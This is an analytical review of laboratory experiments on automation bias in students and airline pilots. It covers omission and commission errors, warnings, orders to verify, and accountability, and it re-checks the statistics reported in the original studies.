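# Laboratory experiments on training pilots to resist automation bias

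## What automation bias is and how the experiments measured it

Automation bias is using an automated aid's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. Psychologists studying airline cockpits named it in the 1990s. By then, airliners carried computers that flew the aircraft, navigated, worked out fuel-efficient routes and detected faults. The aviation industry and its regulators had pushed for more of these aids because human error caused so many accidents. Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago and Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center in California, later at San Francisco State University, suspected that the aids would prevent some errors but cause new kinds.

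Researchers went on to test remedies in the laboratory. They warned students and airline pilots about the bias, ordered them to check the aid, held them accountable for their performance or gave them practice. The gains were modest. An explicit warning reduced one kind of error among students but not another, and researchers reported no such gain among professional pilots. The same remedies are the obvious ones to try with anyone who works from a computer's advice, including military staff officers who use language models (AI systems that generate text) to summarise reports or draft plans. How much readers can conclude from the old results depends a good deal on how the experimenters counted errors.

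### Omission and commission errors

A decision aid alerts a person to events, recommends actions, or does both. Its user can make two kinds of error. An omission error is a failure to respond to a problem because the aid did not report it. For example, an engine gauge might drift into the red without triggering an alert, and a crew used to waiting for alerts would do nothing. A commission error is following an aid's wrong directive although other available information contradicts it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a flight simulator case in which the alerting display indicated an engine fire that did not exist. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, though the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of a fire.

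Both errors come from using automated cues as what *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) calls "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a rule of thumb, in this case "act when the aid announces something, otherwise carry on". This rule works well as long as the aid is nearly always right, but it fails whenever the aid fails.

The definition of a commission error covers two different lapses. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA Ames on this research, includes both following a directive without verifying it (checking it against independent information before acting) and following it despite contrary indications. People who make the second kind of error may have seen those indications and discounted them. An experiment that records only which button a person pressed cannot distinguish the two lapses. The difference matters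 for training because an order to look at the gauges can help only people who were not already looking.

A related term, automation complacency, means checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. It concerns how people monitor, whereas automation bias concerns what they decide, and an omission error can be an instance of both. Omission errors might also have nothing to do with automation, since people may miss things on dull monitoring tasks whether or not they have an aid. Ruling that out requires a comparison group without an aid, which the baseline experiment described below included.

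### Three proposed causes

The researchers began with three possible explanations for automation bias. The simplest was that people want to save effort. Scanning instruments is tedious, the aid is usually right, and most people will take the easier route if they can. Skitka told Aviation Today that an operator might ask why they should bother to scan and monitor if the computer will get it right anyway.

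Another possible explanation was deference to authority. People tend to comply with those they regard as authorities, and many think a computer is better informed than they are. If so, a pilot might well check the gauge, see that it disagrees with the directive, and follow the directive anyway. Aviation Today adds a variant based more on self-doubt than on trust in the machine. A pilot who has not followed events closely assumes that he has fallen behind, because that seems to him more likely than a fault in the hardware or programming.

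The last explanation is that people treat the aid as a colleague. People often work less hard in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing, and they feel less answerable for a task that others share. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three thought of only 75% as many uses for a common object as people working alone, and made more than twice as many errors when detecting brief flashes on a screen. If users think of an automated monitor as a second crew member, they may slacken in the same way. This is far from certain, because the experiment studied human groups and applies to automated aids only by analogy.

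These causes can operate together, and each would produce the same missed event or wrong button press. Experimenters tried to distinguish them only later. The causes suggest different remedies. Someone who is saving effort needs a reason to work harder, someone who defers to authority needs grounds for doubting the aid, and someone who has handed over responsibility needs to be made responsible again.

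### The engine-fire simulation of 1992

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, reported some of the earliest evidence, from a simulation in which airline crews dealt with an engine shutdown using either a paper checklist or one of two electronic ones. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, describe two such electronic designs built into a NASA research simulator. One required the crew to acknowledge each completed item by hand, while the other sensed the state of the aircraft and marked items complete automatically.

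The study became well known for two figures. Aviation Today, which credits the work only to "other researchers", reports that 75% of the crews with auto-sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of the pilots with paper. In many retellings, it was the wrong engine. The abstract of the 1992 paper gives no percentages, but its conclusion is consistent with these figures. It states that a checklist that encourages crews to rely on it for the system's state, instead of checking the system itself, discourages them from gathering information and may lead to dangerous errors.

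The study probably used very few crews. Degani and Palmer tested twelve crews from one airline on a routine trip of four short flights, with the same three kinds of checklist, and the 1992 paper, by the same two researchers and Mosier, very likely draws on the same simulation. If they divided the crews evenly, each checklist had four, and 75% against 25% means three crews against one, a difference that could easily be luck. The study also found that asking crews to carry out steps from memory discouraged them from gathering information too, though retellings tend to omit this. This result fits the effort explanation better than the other two, because a memorised routine involves no computer but still saves crews the trouble of looking, as an automatic checklist does.

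### The W/PANES task

Errors are hard to count in a realistic flight simulation. Crews are scarce, each meets only a few critical events, and a pilot who shuts down an engine on conflicting evidence can sometimes defend the decision. For their experiments with students, Skitka and Mosier used a much simpler task, W/PANES (Workload/PerformANcE Simulation), which NASA Ames developed in 1989. It ran on a desktop computer with a joystick and a box of response buttons, and it divided the screen into four quarters, which Skitka describes in detail.

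The tracking task was at the top right of the screen. A circular target drifted throughout the trial, and the student used the joystick to keep it lined up with a symbol for the aircraft, correcting for heading on one axis and altitude on the other. This task needed the most constant attention. A map below it showed a pink square, representing the aircraft, moving from left to right. When the square touched a red or blue triangle, called a waypoint, the student pressed the button of the matching colour, as if radioing a position to the ground. The lower left of the screen held a set of gauges with red zones at both ends. If one gauge entered the red, the student pressed that gauge's button; if three entered the red together, the student pressed a reset button. If the student didn't respond, a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, and the screen no longer showed that anything had been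 missed.

The top left quarter contained the decision aid, the Automated Monitoring Aid. It displayed a message when an event occurred and recommended a response. A student who trusted these messages could keep his eyes on the tracking task and rarely look at the map or the gauges.

A full session had eight trials of 8 minutes and 20 seconds each, with 100 events in all: 22 waypoints, 22 occasions for the reset button and 56 single-gauge events. The aid worked properly on 88 of the 100 events. On six it displayed nothing although the event called for a response, which created an opportunity for an omission error. On the other six it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted, such as announcing that a gauge was in the red when it was not, which created an opportunity for a commission error. Each set of six included two events of each type. The aid was therefore 94% reliable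 in announcing events and 94% reliable in the directives it gave.

The experimenters told every student with an aid that it was not completely reliable and could miss events or give faulty information, but that the gauges and the map were 100% accurate. This rule made errors easy to count. A student who followed a directive that conflicted with a gauge had made an error by the standards of his own instructions, so no expert had to judge afterwards whether the decision was reasonable. The rule also made the task less realistic, since instruments in real aircraft do fail, and a pilot who sees two sources disagree has to work out which one to believe. W/PANES tested only whether people would use the better source when they knew which it was.

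The experimenters scored omissions leniently. Any response to an unannounced event, even pressing the wrong button, counted as noticing it, so only a failure to respond counted as a miss. They scored any response that agreed with the false directive as a commission error.

### The baseline experiment

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick of NASA Ames ran the comparison with 80 undergraduates and published it in 1999 in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies*. Half the students worked with the aid. The other half had the same displays and events but no aid, and were not told about one. All the students had two five-minute practice runs with feedback before the trials. Skitka's report to NASA gives the results as averages per student.

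| Measure | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Missed events, of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, of six | 3.92 | not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

General inattention to dull tasks cannot explain the difference in omission errors, because the unaided students had the same dull task and had to do more of it themselves. Both groups faced the same six events with no prompt. Students who had an aid for the rest of the session missed about 41% of these events, while students who had never had one missed 3%. The gap is roughly one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

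The unaided students cannot serve as a control group for commission errors, because they received no directives to follow. Among the students with the aid, only one resisted all six wrong directives. Nearly half followed five or six of them, and 23% followed all six. Some of these errors might have been ordinary slips, but the unaided students' scores suggest that few were. Subtracting their scores on the 88 ordinary events and the six unannounced ones from their overall score leaves almost exactly six points, which is full marks on the six events where the other group received a false directive.

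Even so, students who had the aid scored five points higher over the whole session. Compared with students who worked without it, they gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events, a little over two fewer on the events the aid missed, and about four fewer where it was wrong. Training people simply to ignore the aid would therefore lose about 11 correct responses to regain about six. The goal is calibrated reliance, meaning that people accept the aid's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. A count of omission and commission errors measures only the second of these.

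The aid's overall benefit also depends on how often it fails. If the students' error rates had stayed the same, the advantage would have vanished once the aid was wrong or silent on about one event in five, rather than the 12 in 100 used in the experiment. This is a rough calculation, and students would probably have checked a worse aid more often. It also gives a late position report the same weight as an engine shutdown, which no pilot would do.

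Two further results weaken the case that students relied on the aid to save effort. Students with the aid did no better at the tracking task, so it did not benefit from any attention they withdrew from the gauges. They also didn't find the session easier, or report trying less hard, than the students who did everything themselves. The effort explanation may still be right, since people judge their own effort poorly and the questions were mainly about whether they had tried to improve from one trial to the next.

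After the session, the students estimated on average that the aid had announced 81.35% of events and that 81.89% of its directives had been correct. The true figure for both was 94%. The students followed about two in three of the wrong directives even though they believed that nearly one directive in five was wrong and knew that the gauge beside the aid was always right. All 40 remembered afterwards that the gauges were accurate, and only three described the aid as perfectly reliable (those three also estimated how often it had failed). An exaggerated belief in the aid's accuracy therefore cannot fully explain why they followed it, and a warning that only lowers people's opinion of an aid might do little to help them. However, the students made these estimates after seeing whatever failures they were going to notice, and they may have thought better of the aid while they were using it.

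### Two discrepancies in the NASA report

Two statements in the report to NASA do not fit its own numbers. In one, Skitka says the aided students were 65% accurate on the six unannounced events, but they missed an average of 2.44, so their accuracy was 59%. Aviation Today's account of the 1999 article gives error rates of 41% with the aid and 3% without, which match the averages. It gives 65% as the rate at which students followed false prompts, which matches the average of 3.92 out of six. Skitka most likely used this commission error rate by mistake in a sentence about omission accuracy.

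The other discrepancy is about which students made the errors. Skitka correlated each student's errors with their answers to a questionnaire about how often the aid had failed. She writes that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors of both kinds, but her table shows that the more failures a student estimated, the fewer errors that student made. Estimates of wrong directives had a correlation of −0.35 with omission errors and −0.44 with commission errors, both statistically significant. The correlations for estimates of missed events were weaker, at −0.32 and −0.28. Skitka seems to have treated estimates of failures as estimates of reliability when she wrote the text. Aviation Today reports no correlations from the 1999 article, so the judgment rests on the NASA report alone, where the table is more trustworthy than the text.

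It also agrees with the other correlations. Students who said that the aid made them more accurate committed more errors (0.44 for omissions, 0.59 for commissions), as did students who said that it let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints (0.44 and 0.66). With the signs as the table prints them, students who relied on the aid and thought well of it made more errors, and those who had noticed its failures made fewer, which removes the contradiction in what Skitka found "somewhat contradictory". The strong correlation for responsibility is the best evidence in this experiment for the third proposed cause, though students who had just spent an hour following the aid may have described it as being in charge whatever their reason for following it.

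## Experiments with students: briefings, orders to verify and accountability

In their earlier experiments, Skitka and Mosier told students that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map, but did not tell them that they had to. With Burdick and Rosenblatt, they then tested a firmer instruction and the effect of explaining automation bias to students before they started work. In a separate experiment, they made students accountable for their performance.

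### The briefing experiment

Skitka's report to NASA describes the first of these experiments, in which 144 students took part for course credit. Forty-eight worked alone on the W/PANES flight task, and the other 96 worked in pairs. One student in each pair acted as pilot, did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The other helped to watch the displays while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Each pair and each student working alone produced one set of scores, making 96 sets in all. Having a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error.

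Each session had four trials, half as many as in the baseline experiment, but the aid still missed six events and gave six wrong directives. If each trial again had 12 or 13 events, the aid failed on nearly one event in four. These students would then have had more reason than the earlier ones to notice that the aid could fail.

Every student heard the same warning as in the baseline experiment, that the aid was fallible but the gauges and the map were not. The experimenters stressed that the student's job was to respond correctly, and then gave one of three instructions:

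- **May verify.** This was the ordinary instruction from the earlier experiments. Students heard that they could check the aid's directives against the relevant indicators.
- **Must verify.** Students heard that they must check every directive in this way.
- **Error briefing.** Students heard that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, and that this leads to two particular kinds of error. The experimenters explained omission and commission errors and how to prevent them, which meant watching the displays even when the aid was silent and checking what it recommended. They also told these students to verify all directives.

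The error briefing thus contained the must-verify order as well as an explanation. No group received the explanation without the order.

For half the students, the word "Verify" also appeared on the screen with each directive. The researchers hoped this would reduce commission errors in particular.

| Instruction | Wrong directives followed, of six (average) | Standard deviation | Share of wrong directives followed |
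|---|---|---|---|
| May verify | 3.84 | 1.61 | 64% |
| Must verify | 3.31 | 2.12 | 55% |
| Error briefing | 2.59 | 1.72 | 43% |

The students who received the ordinary instruction performed almost exactly like those in the baseline experiment, who had followed 3.92 wrong directives on average. Those who received the spoken error briefing followed 1.25 fewer than the ordinary group, a useful reduction of about a third. They still followed 43% of the wrong directives, even though they had just heard about this mistake and had orders to avoid it, and the correct reading was on the same screen.

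Omission errors averaged 1.85 out of a possible six across the whole experiment. Skitka found that the instructions, the on-screen prompt and the second crew member had no significant effect on these errors.

The prompt had no significant effect on commission errors either. It accompanied every directive, right or wrong, so it did not show students which ones needed checking, and they could easily learn to ignore it. It could not have done much to reduce omission errors, because when the aid missed an event, there was no message for the prompt to appear in.

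Students could have made fewer commission errors without checking the gauges more. Skitka notes that the aid's directives always recommended an action, while the gauges usually implied that none was needed. A student who became more hesitant and ignored some of the aid's messages would therefore have made fewer commission errors. This hesitancy would not have reduced omission errors, so it fits the results. It would also have reduced correct responses when the aid was right. Skitka gives no scores for ordinary events under each instruction, so it is unclear whether the briefing produced calibrated reliance or only general caution.

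### Checking the statistics

Skitka reports that the effect of the instructions on commission errors was F(2, 72) = 12.80. The F statistic compares the differences between the groups' averages with the variation in scores within the groups. If the instructions made no difference, F would usually be around 1, and in this experiment a value above about 3.1 would count as statistically significant. Chance alone would produce a value of at least 12.80 only about twice in 100,000 experiments, so this result would be very strong evidence that the instructions made a difference.

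The averages and standard deviations that she prints imply a much smaller value. With 96 sets of scores and three instructions, each instruction had 32. The calculation has three steps:

1. **Variation between groups.** The overall average was 3.25. The three groups' averages differ from it by +0.59, +0.06 and −0.66, and the squares of these differences add up to 0.787. Multiplying by 32, the size of each group, and dividing by 2, one less than the number of groups, gives 12.6.
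2. **Variation within groups.** The squares of the three standard deviations are 2.59, 4.49 and 2.96. Their average is 3.35.
3. **The ratio.** F = 12.6 ÷ 3.35, or about 3.8.

An F of 3.8 is still significant, but only modestly. Chance would produce a value at least that large in about 3% of experiments.

The numbers in this calculation appear to be sound. Error counts must be whole numbers, and totals of 123, 106 and 83 errors in groups of 32 give exactly the three printed averages. The totals add up to 312 errors in 96 sets of scores, which gives the overall average of 3.25 that Skitka reports. The group figures also imply the overall standard deviation she reports, 1.88.

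Her analysis could have produced a somewhat different F because it also included crew size, the on-screen prompt and the order of the trials. If these factors explained some of the variation within the groups, less would remain as random error and F would rise. But for F to reach 12.80, the factors and their combinations would have had to explain more than three-quarters of that variation. Effects that large would have been obvious, and Skitka states that only the instructions affected commission errors.

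The most likely explanation is a mistake in writing up the result. The variation between groups is 12.6, close to the printed 12.80, so she may have copied that number from the computer output instead of the F beside it. A misprint of 12.80 for 3.80 would explain it about as well. The report contains similar mistakes, including the 65% accuracy figure in the baseline experiment. Skitka also writes that 51% of participants in the briefing experiment made at least one omission error, which is impossible given the average, the standard deviation and her statement that fewer than 30% made three or more. She probably meant that 51% made at least two.

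The smaller F matters most for the comparisons between pairs of instructions. Skitka used Tukey tests, which require a larger difference than usual for significance, because making several comparisons increases the likelihood of finding a large difference by chance. With a within-group variation of 3.35, the difference has to be about 1.1 errors.

| Comparison | Difference in commission errors | Approximate 95% interval | Larger than 1.1? |
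|---|---|---|---|
| Error briefing against may verify | 1.25 fewer | 0.42 to 2.08 fewer | Yes |
| Error briefing against must verify | 0.72 fewer | 0.24 more to 1.68 fewer | No |
| Must verify against may verify | 0.53 fewer | 0.41 more to 1.47 fewer | No |

The intervals are not adjusted for there being three comparisons, so they are if anything too narrow. They support Skitka's statement that the error briefing worked better than the ordinary instruction, but not her statement that it also worked better than the must-verify instruction. For that second difference to be significant, the other factors would have had to account for about two-thirds of the variation within the groups, which is again hard to reconcile with those factors having no significant effects.

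Skitka concluded that awareness of the errors helped and that an order to verify did not. Only the second comparison isolates awareness, since both groups had the order, and these figures don't show whether the explanation added anything to the order. The experiment does show that the order and the explanation together worked better than an invitation to check.

The order may still have helped. The must-verify group made about half an error fewer than the ordinary group, and the interval includes an improvement larger than the one Skitka observed from the full briefing. With 32 sets of scores per group, the experiment was likely to detect a difference only if it was about 1.3 errors or more. Scores also varied most in the must-verify group, which would happen if some students obeyed the order and others ignored it, but a difference in spread of this size could easily be due to chance.

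*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) reported the experiment in the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology*. Its abstract repeats the main conclusion, that training about automation bias reduced commission errors, but gives no averages or test statistics, so it can't be used to determine which F is correct. The full analysis of variance table or the students' original scores would resolve this. For now, the difference between the error briefing and the ordinary instruction is reasonably secure, but the ranking of the other two comparisons is uncertain.

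### Which kind of error fell

The sources also differ on which error the briefing reduced. In 1998 the same research group presented the student experiment at a conference, along with a parallel one with professional pilots. According to the abstract of that paper, training about automation bias reduced omission errors in students. According to the NASA report and the abstract of the 2000 article, it reduced commission errors and left omission errors unchanged.

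The later version is almost certainly right. Skitka gives averages and standard deviations for commission errors under each instruction, and they show the reduction. She reports separately that nothing in the experiment significantly affected omission errors, and she repeats the distinction in her discussion. The 2000 abstract, from a journal article devoted to the student experiment, makes the same distinction. The 1998 abstract has one sentence on the subject and no figures. The simplest explanation is that someone wrote "omission" for "commission". The conference paper may have used earlier, incomplete results, but nothing in the later accounts suggests that the finding changed. Anyone who relies on the 1998 abstract alone will believe that briefings help people notice what an aid has missed, although the experiment found no significant effect on omission errors.

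The failure to find fewer omission errors is only weak evidence that the briefing did not reduce them. Omission errors were less common than commission errors, averaging 1.85 against 3.25, but varied about as much from one student to another. If the briefing had reduced them by a third, as it did commission errors, the difference would have been about 0.6 of an error, and an experiment of this size would have had little more than a one-in-four chance of detecting it. Skitka did not report the average number of omission errors for each instruction, so readers cannot tell whether they fell slightly, rose or stayed level.

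There are still good reasons to expect a briefing to help less with omissions. A wrong directive appears at a particular moment, and a student who remembers the briefing can check the relevant gauge before pressing the button. When the aid misses an event, nothing on the screen reminds the student to check. To catch the event, the student has to follow the briefing's instruction to keep scanning the gauges and the map for the whole session, including the long stretches when the aid is working well, while also tracking a moving target.

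### Making students accountable

Accountability is meant to give people a new reason to follow an instruction, which the instruction alone does not provide. In a master's thesis at Arizona State University, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) distinguishes accountability from responsibility. Responsibility is an obligation someone has in advance, whereas accountability is a readiness to explain one's actions and judgments to other people who matter.

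Psychologists had reasons to think that accountability would help. In experiments from the 1980s that Wilkins reviews, Philip Tetlock found that people who expected to justify their judgments gave less undue weight to the first information they received. They were also less inclined to blame someone's character for behaviour that the situation explained. Another of his experiments suggested that people thought in more complex ways when they expected to justify their views to someone who held a different position. In a review, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that accountability usually worked best when people did not know their audience's opinion and learned before deciding that they would have to justify themselves. People who know the audience's opinion can simply agree with it. These experiments, however, concerned judgments about people and issues rather than the monitoring of gauges.

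Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, tested accountability with 181 students working with an automated aid. One group was held accountable for overall performance, another for the accuracy of their decisions, a third for the speed of their responses and a fourth for their tracking. A fifth group was not held accountable for anything. Students could check the aid on a second monitor, and the researchers recorded when they did so, which the briefing experiment had no means of doing.

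Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors, but those held accountable for their speed or tracking did not. Wilkins, summarising the experiment, credits accountability with reducing both omission and commission errors. Accountability looked better than the error briefing mainly on omissions, where the briefing had no detectable effect.

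The record of checking also helped distinguish students who never looked at the contrary evidence from those who looked and discounted it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick concluded that both happened. They attributed omission errors to lapses in vigilance, but commission errors partly to students not taking the available information into account and partly to their believing that the aid's judgment was superior. If that is right, more checking would remove only some commission errors.

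Only two of the four accountable groups made fewer errors. This rules out the explanation that students improved merely because they felt watched, or because expecting to explain themselves made them try harder at everything. Either effect should have reduced errors in all four groups.

Another possible explanation is that the instructions set goals. Telling students that they would have to answer for their accuracy also told them that the experimenters cared about accuracy, while making them answer for their tracking directed their attention to the tracking target and away from the gauges. The students may have worked on whatever the experimenters named, and might have done the same if they had been told "accuracy matters most" without having to account for it. The experiment could not separate the two explanations because it had no groups that received the same goals without the accountability.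 The group that answered for overall performance is less open to this objection because its instruction did not single out accuracy, but even that instruction told students to attend to the whole task.

The briefing experiment offers a little indirect evidence on this point. The must-verify instruction gave students a clear goal, to check every directive, but did not hold them accountable for it, and the reduction was too small to distinguish from chance. This could mean that students need some accountability before they will act on a goal. But the comparison is across two experiments, and students might resist the chore of checking more than a general call for accuracy.

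Stating a goal in a training course takes no extra work, but accountability requires someone to examine people's decisions afterwards and ask for reasons, and it probably loses its effect if nobody ever does. Wilkins also lists as an unanswered question whether accountability can direct people's effort towards a specific goal in a complicated system. The five-condition experiment had already partly answered this, since whether students' errors fell depended on what they were held accountable for.

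### Feeling accountable and being held accountable

Two earlier reports on the group's accountability research instead describe results for participants who saw themselves as accountable. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, summarised one experiment with students and another with commercial pilots. In both, participants who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to verify that it was working correctly and made significantly fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, reported the same kind of result.

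A perception of accountability is much weaker evidence than an assigned condition. Random assignment should spread conscientious and careless people evenly across groups, but people who say they felt accountable have sorted themselves into that group. They may be the conscientious ones, who would have checked the aid whatever they were told. Some may even have inferred that they felt accountable from noticing how much they checked. The two 1996 summaries therefore show that careful users tend to feel accountable, but not that an organisation can make users careful by announcing that it will hold them to account.

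The student experiment published in 2000 is more persuasive because it reports the effects of conditions the experimenters assigned. Its result did not extend straightforwardly to professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no significant effect when they assigned accountability to airline pilots.

Wilkins found only two published studies of accountability in people working with automation, the first being the one with 181 students. In the second, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) gave 52 undergraduates a simulated combat identification task. The students searched a visual display with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable, and some of them were held accountable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among accountable students. The result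 suggests that accountability helped students when the aid was less reliable, though each of the four combinations of reliability and accountability had only about 13 students.

Wilkins argues that the earlier research has limited application elsewhere because the researcher acted as an authority figure and stayed with the participants during the experiment. People comply more readily when someone in authority is near, so some of the benefit may have come from the researcher's presence. To test this, Wilkins had 40 people play a simulation in which they shared resources with an automated agent. Half were told beforehand that they would be interviewed afterwards, and half that nobody was collecting data.

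The two groups differed significantly in how much they shared, in their own scores and in the agent's scores. They did not differ significantly on Wilkins's measure of accountability, a question about how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. Either the question was a poor measure or something other than accountability changed their behaviour. The group without an interview had also heard that its results did not count, so the differences may reflect whether participants thought the task mattered. The experiment did not measure omission or commission errors.

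In a more recent experiment, reported in *Check the box!* (2023), 93 people worked on a personnel selection task with an AI system. The researchers told one group that the system made errors, told another that its members were responsible for the decision, and told a control group neither. They recorded how thoroughly people examined the information behind the system's output, which was available at several levels of detail.

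On the first task, the students who knew about the errors made an average of 22 clicks in the detailed view at the second level, compared with 12 in the control group and 15 in the responsibility group. They spent about 74 seconds in that view, compared with 48 and 55, but only 121 seconds on the rest of the level, compared with 234 and 207. The warning seems to have shifted their attention towards the details without making them spend more time overall, while the appeal to responsibility changed little. Standard deviations were often larger than the averages, so the smaller differences mean very little.

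This comparison suggests the opposite of the student experiments, in which accountability seemed at least as useful as a briefing. Wilkins's distinction may partly explain the difference. People who are told that a decision is their responsibility have an obligation, but they do not necessarily expect to have to explain the decision. The participants were also choosing among job applicants, with no moving target to track or gauges to scan, so they had more freedom to decide how long to look.

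None of these experiments established how long the effects last. In the briefing experiment, students heard the explanation, practised for five minutes and then began four trials, which took about eight minutes each if they were as long as those in the baseline experiment. Wilkins observes that most experiments on accountability were also short, and that accountability may be of little use in some systems if people need frequent reminders of it.

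## Experiments with professional pilots

Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues tested airline pilots in two experiments, first flying alone and later in crews. The pilots made many errors in both, although they should be harder to mislead than undergraduates because they know what an engine fire looks like and are trained to check one instrument against another. The researchers could not detect any benefit from their remedies, but these experiments were much smaller than the ones with students and could have missed a real benefit.

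### The simulator and its planted failures

The pilots used a part-task simulator, which reproduces only the displays and controls that matter for the tasks under study. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. The 747-400 has a glass cockpit, a flight deck built around computer displays and a flight management computer. Its pilots spend much of a flight giving the automation targets and watching it reach them. For example, when air traffic control assigns a new altitude, the pilots enter it, the autopilot climbs or descends, and the pilots check that the aircraft has reached the assigned altitude.

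The researchers planted three failures that triggered no alert. The automation loaded an altitude different from the assigned one, did not carry out a heading change, and loaded the wrong radio frequency, which could leave a pilot calling the wrong controller or nobody. A pilot who did not respond to one of these failures made an omission error.

These failures were probably harder to see than the ones the students faced. A gauge in its red zone looks abnormal, but a misloaded altitude looks normal, so a pilot has to compare the value in the system with the controller's instruction to catch it. The heading failure required pilots to notice that something had not happened. Pilots often do not fully understand how the automation's modes work, and many displays show little about what the automation is doing, so even an attentive pilot may not know what to expect.

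The fourth failure, the false engine fire, gave pilots an opportunity to make a commission error. The alert came from the engine indication and crew alerting system (EICAS), which displays engine readings and warnings. None of the five other indicators that the researchers had mentioned before the flight confirmed the fire.

### Accountability and missed failures

In the 1998 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, about 25 airline pilots flew the simulator alone. All of them already flew glass-cockpit aircraft, so they were familiar with this kind of automation. The researchers made some of them accountable for their performance and compared them with pilots who were not.

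The pilots' omission rates reached 55%, compared with 41% in the baseline experiment with students. The two figures are not really comparable, because the automation failures the pilots faced were fewer and less conspicuous. The pilot experiment also had no group that flew without automation. Aviation Today describes the students' baseline experiment, published a year later, as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Pilots who set altitudes and frequencies by hand also make mistakes and overlook some of them. The pilot experiment therefore shows how often pilots can miss an automation failure, but not how many of those misses the automation caused.

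The accountability instruction had no significant effect on the pilots' performance. In the later student experiment, making people accountable for their accuracy or overall performance reduced errors. The experiment with pilots had little chance of finding such an effect because, with 12 or 13 pilots in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations or more.

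Suppose that pilots who were not accountable missed half of the three unannounced failures, or 1.5 each on average, and that missing one did not make them more likely to miss another. The standard deviation would then be about 0.87 of a failure, and 1.2 standard deviations would be about one failure. Accountability would therefore have had to prevent roughly two-thirds of the misses for the experiment to detect its effect reliably. Preventing a third of them would still be well worthwhile, but the experiment would probably not have detected it.

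Another, more substantive explanation for the null result is that airline captains are already accountable. They answer to an employer and a regulator throughout their careers, so an experimenter's instruction to explain their decisions may add little, whereas it gives students a new obligation. If so, accountability could matter a great deal to pilots and still show no effect, because the researchers could not create a group of pilots who were free of it.

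### The engine shutdown

Every pilot in the experiment shut down the engine in response to the false alert, although Aviation Today writes "virtually all". Either way, the pilots did far worse than the students, who followed about two in three wrong directives.

Every pilot in both groups made the error during the engine fire event, so the researchers could not use it to compare accountable pilots with the others. The null result for commission errors rests on this event alone. Accountability did not prevent the error in this situation, but a less compelling false alert might have produced a different result.

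Shutting down an engine on a fire warning may be reasonable. An unnecessary shutdown is a nuisance on an aircraft that can fly safely on its remaining engines, whereas an uncontrolled fire could destroy it. If ignoring a real fire were 20 times as bad as shutting down a healthy engine, a pilot should shut the engine down whenever the chance of a real fire is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. Few pilots who saw an EICAS fire warning would put the chance below that, particularly in a simulator, where airlines routinely have them practise engine fires.

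The other indicators change this calculation. Suppose the pilot initially thinks the alert is 90% likely to be right, then sees that none of the five other indicators shows a fire. If a real fire would leave all five normal only once in a thousand times, and a false alert would nearly always do so, the chance of a fire falls to just under 1%. The pilot should then leave the engine running. These numbers are illustrative, and the indicators would be less informative if one fault could disable several of them. But checking them takes seconds and can reverse the decision. The pilots' error is much easier to excuse if they didn't check the indicators than if they checked and shut down the engine anyway.

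The pilots shut down the engine in response to an EICAS fire message alone. Yet on the questionnaire after the flight, they correctly indicated that such a message was not sufficient to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer not to shut down the engine. The researchers had also reminded them of the relevant indicators shortly before take-off. Teaching them to look for confirmation would therefore have repeated a rule they already knew and agreed with.

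The answers don't show what the pilots were thinking during the flight. Someone filling in a questionnaire has time to consider what a careful pilot ought to do, and can infer from the question that the message may have been inadequate. A pilot facing a fire warning may apply a simpler rule. Airlines drill pilots to respond to fires promptly, and pilots may begin the drilled response as soon as they see the warning.

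### False memories of confirming signs

In debriefing, 67% of the pilots remembered signs confirming a fire, although those signs had not been present. Because the group was small, the true figure among similar pilots could plausibly be anywhere from just under half to about four-fifths. Even the low end would be remarkable, since these professionals were describing a serious event that had happened shortly before.

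Mosier and colleagues describe the false memories as memories of cues that the pilots expected. When people recall an event, they reconstruct it partly from what usually happens, and an engine fire usually comes with several warnings. The pilots had probably practised engine fires many times in simulators, with the full set of warnings, and may have confused those occasions with this one. The reminder before the flight may have made false memories more likely by giving the pilots a fresh list of signs to remember.

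Self-justification could have produced the same memories. The pilots believed that an alert alone did not justify a shutdown, yet each of them had just shut down an engine. Remembering a second sign of fire made their action consistent with their belief. Self-justification and ordinary reconstruction would both explain why the false memories supported the decision, because the usual signs of a fire all support a shutdown. The experiment could have separated the two explanations if some pilots had seen the alert and then described it without having had the chance to act, since they would have had the same expectations but no decision to justify.

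Whichever explanation is right, the false memories make it hard to tell which kind of commission error the pilots made. A pilot who says he saw other signs of a fire may have checked the other indicators hastily and misread them, or may never have looked at them. His account would be the same in either case, and he might sincerely believe it. The student accountability experiment avoided this problem by recording when its participants looked at the information that could contradict the aid.

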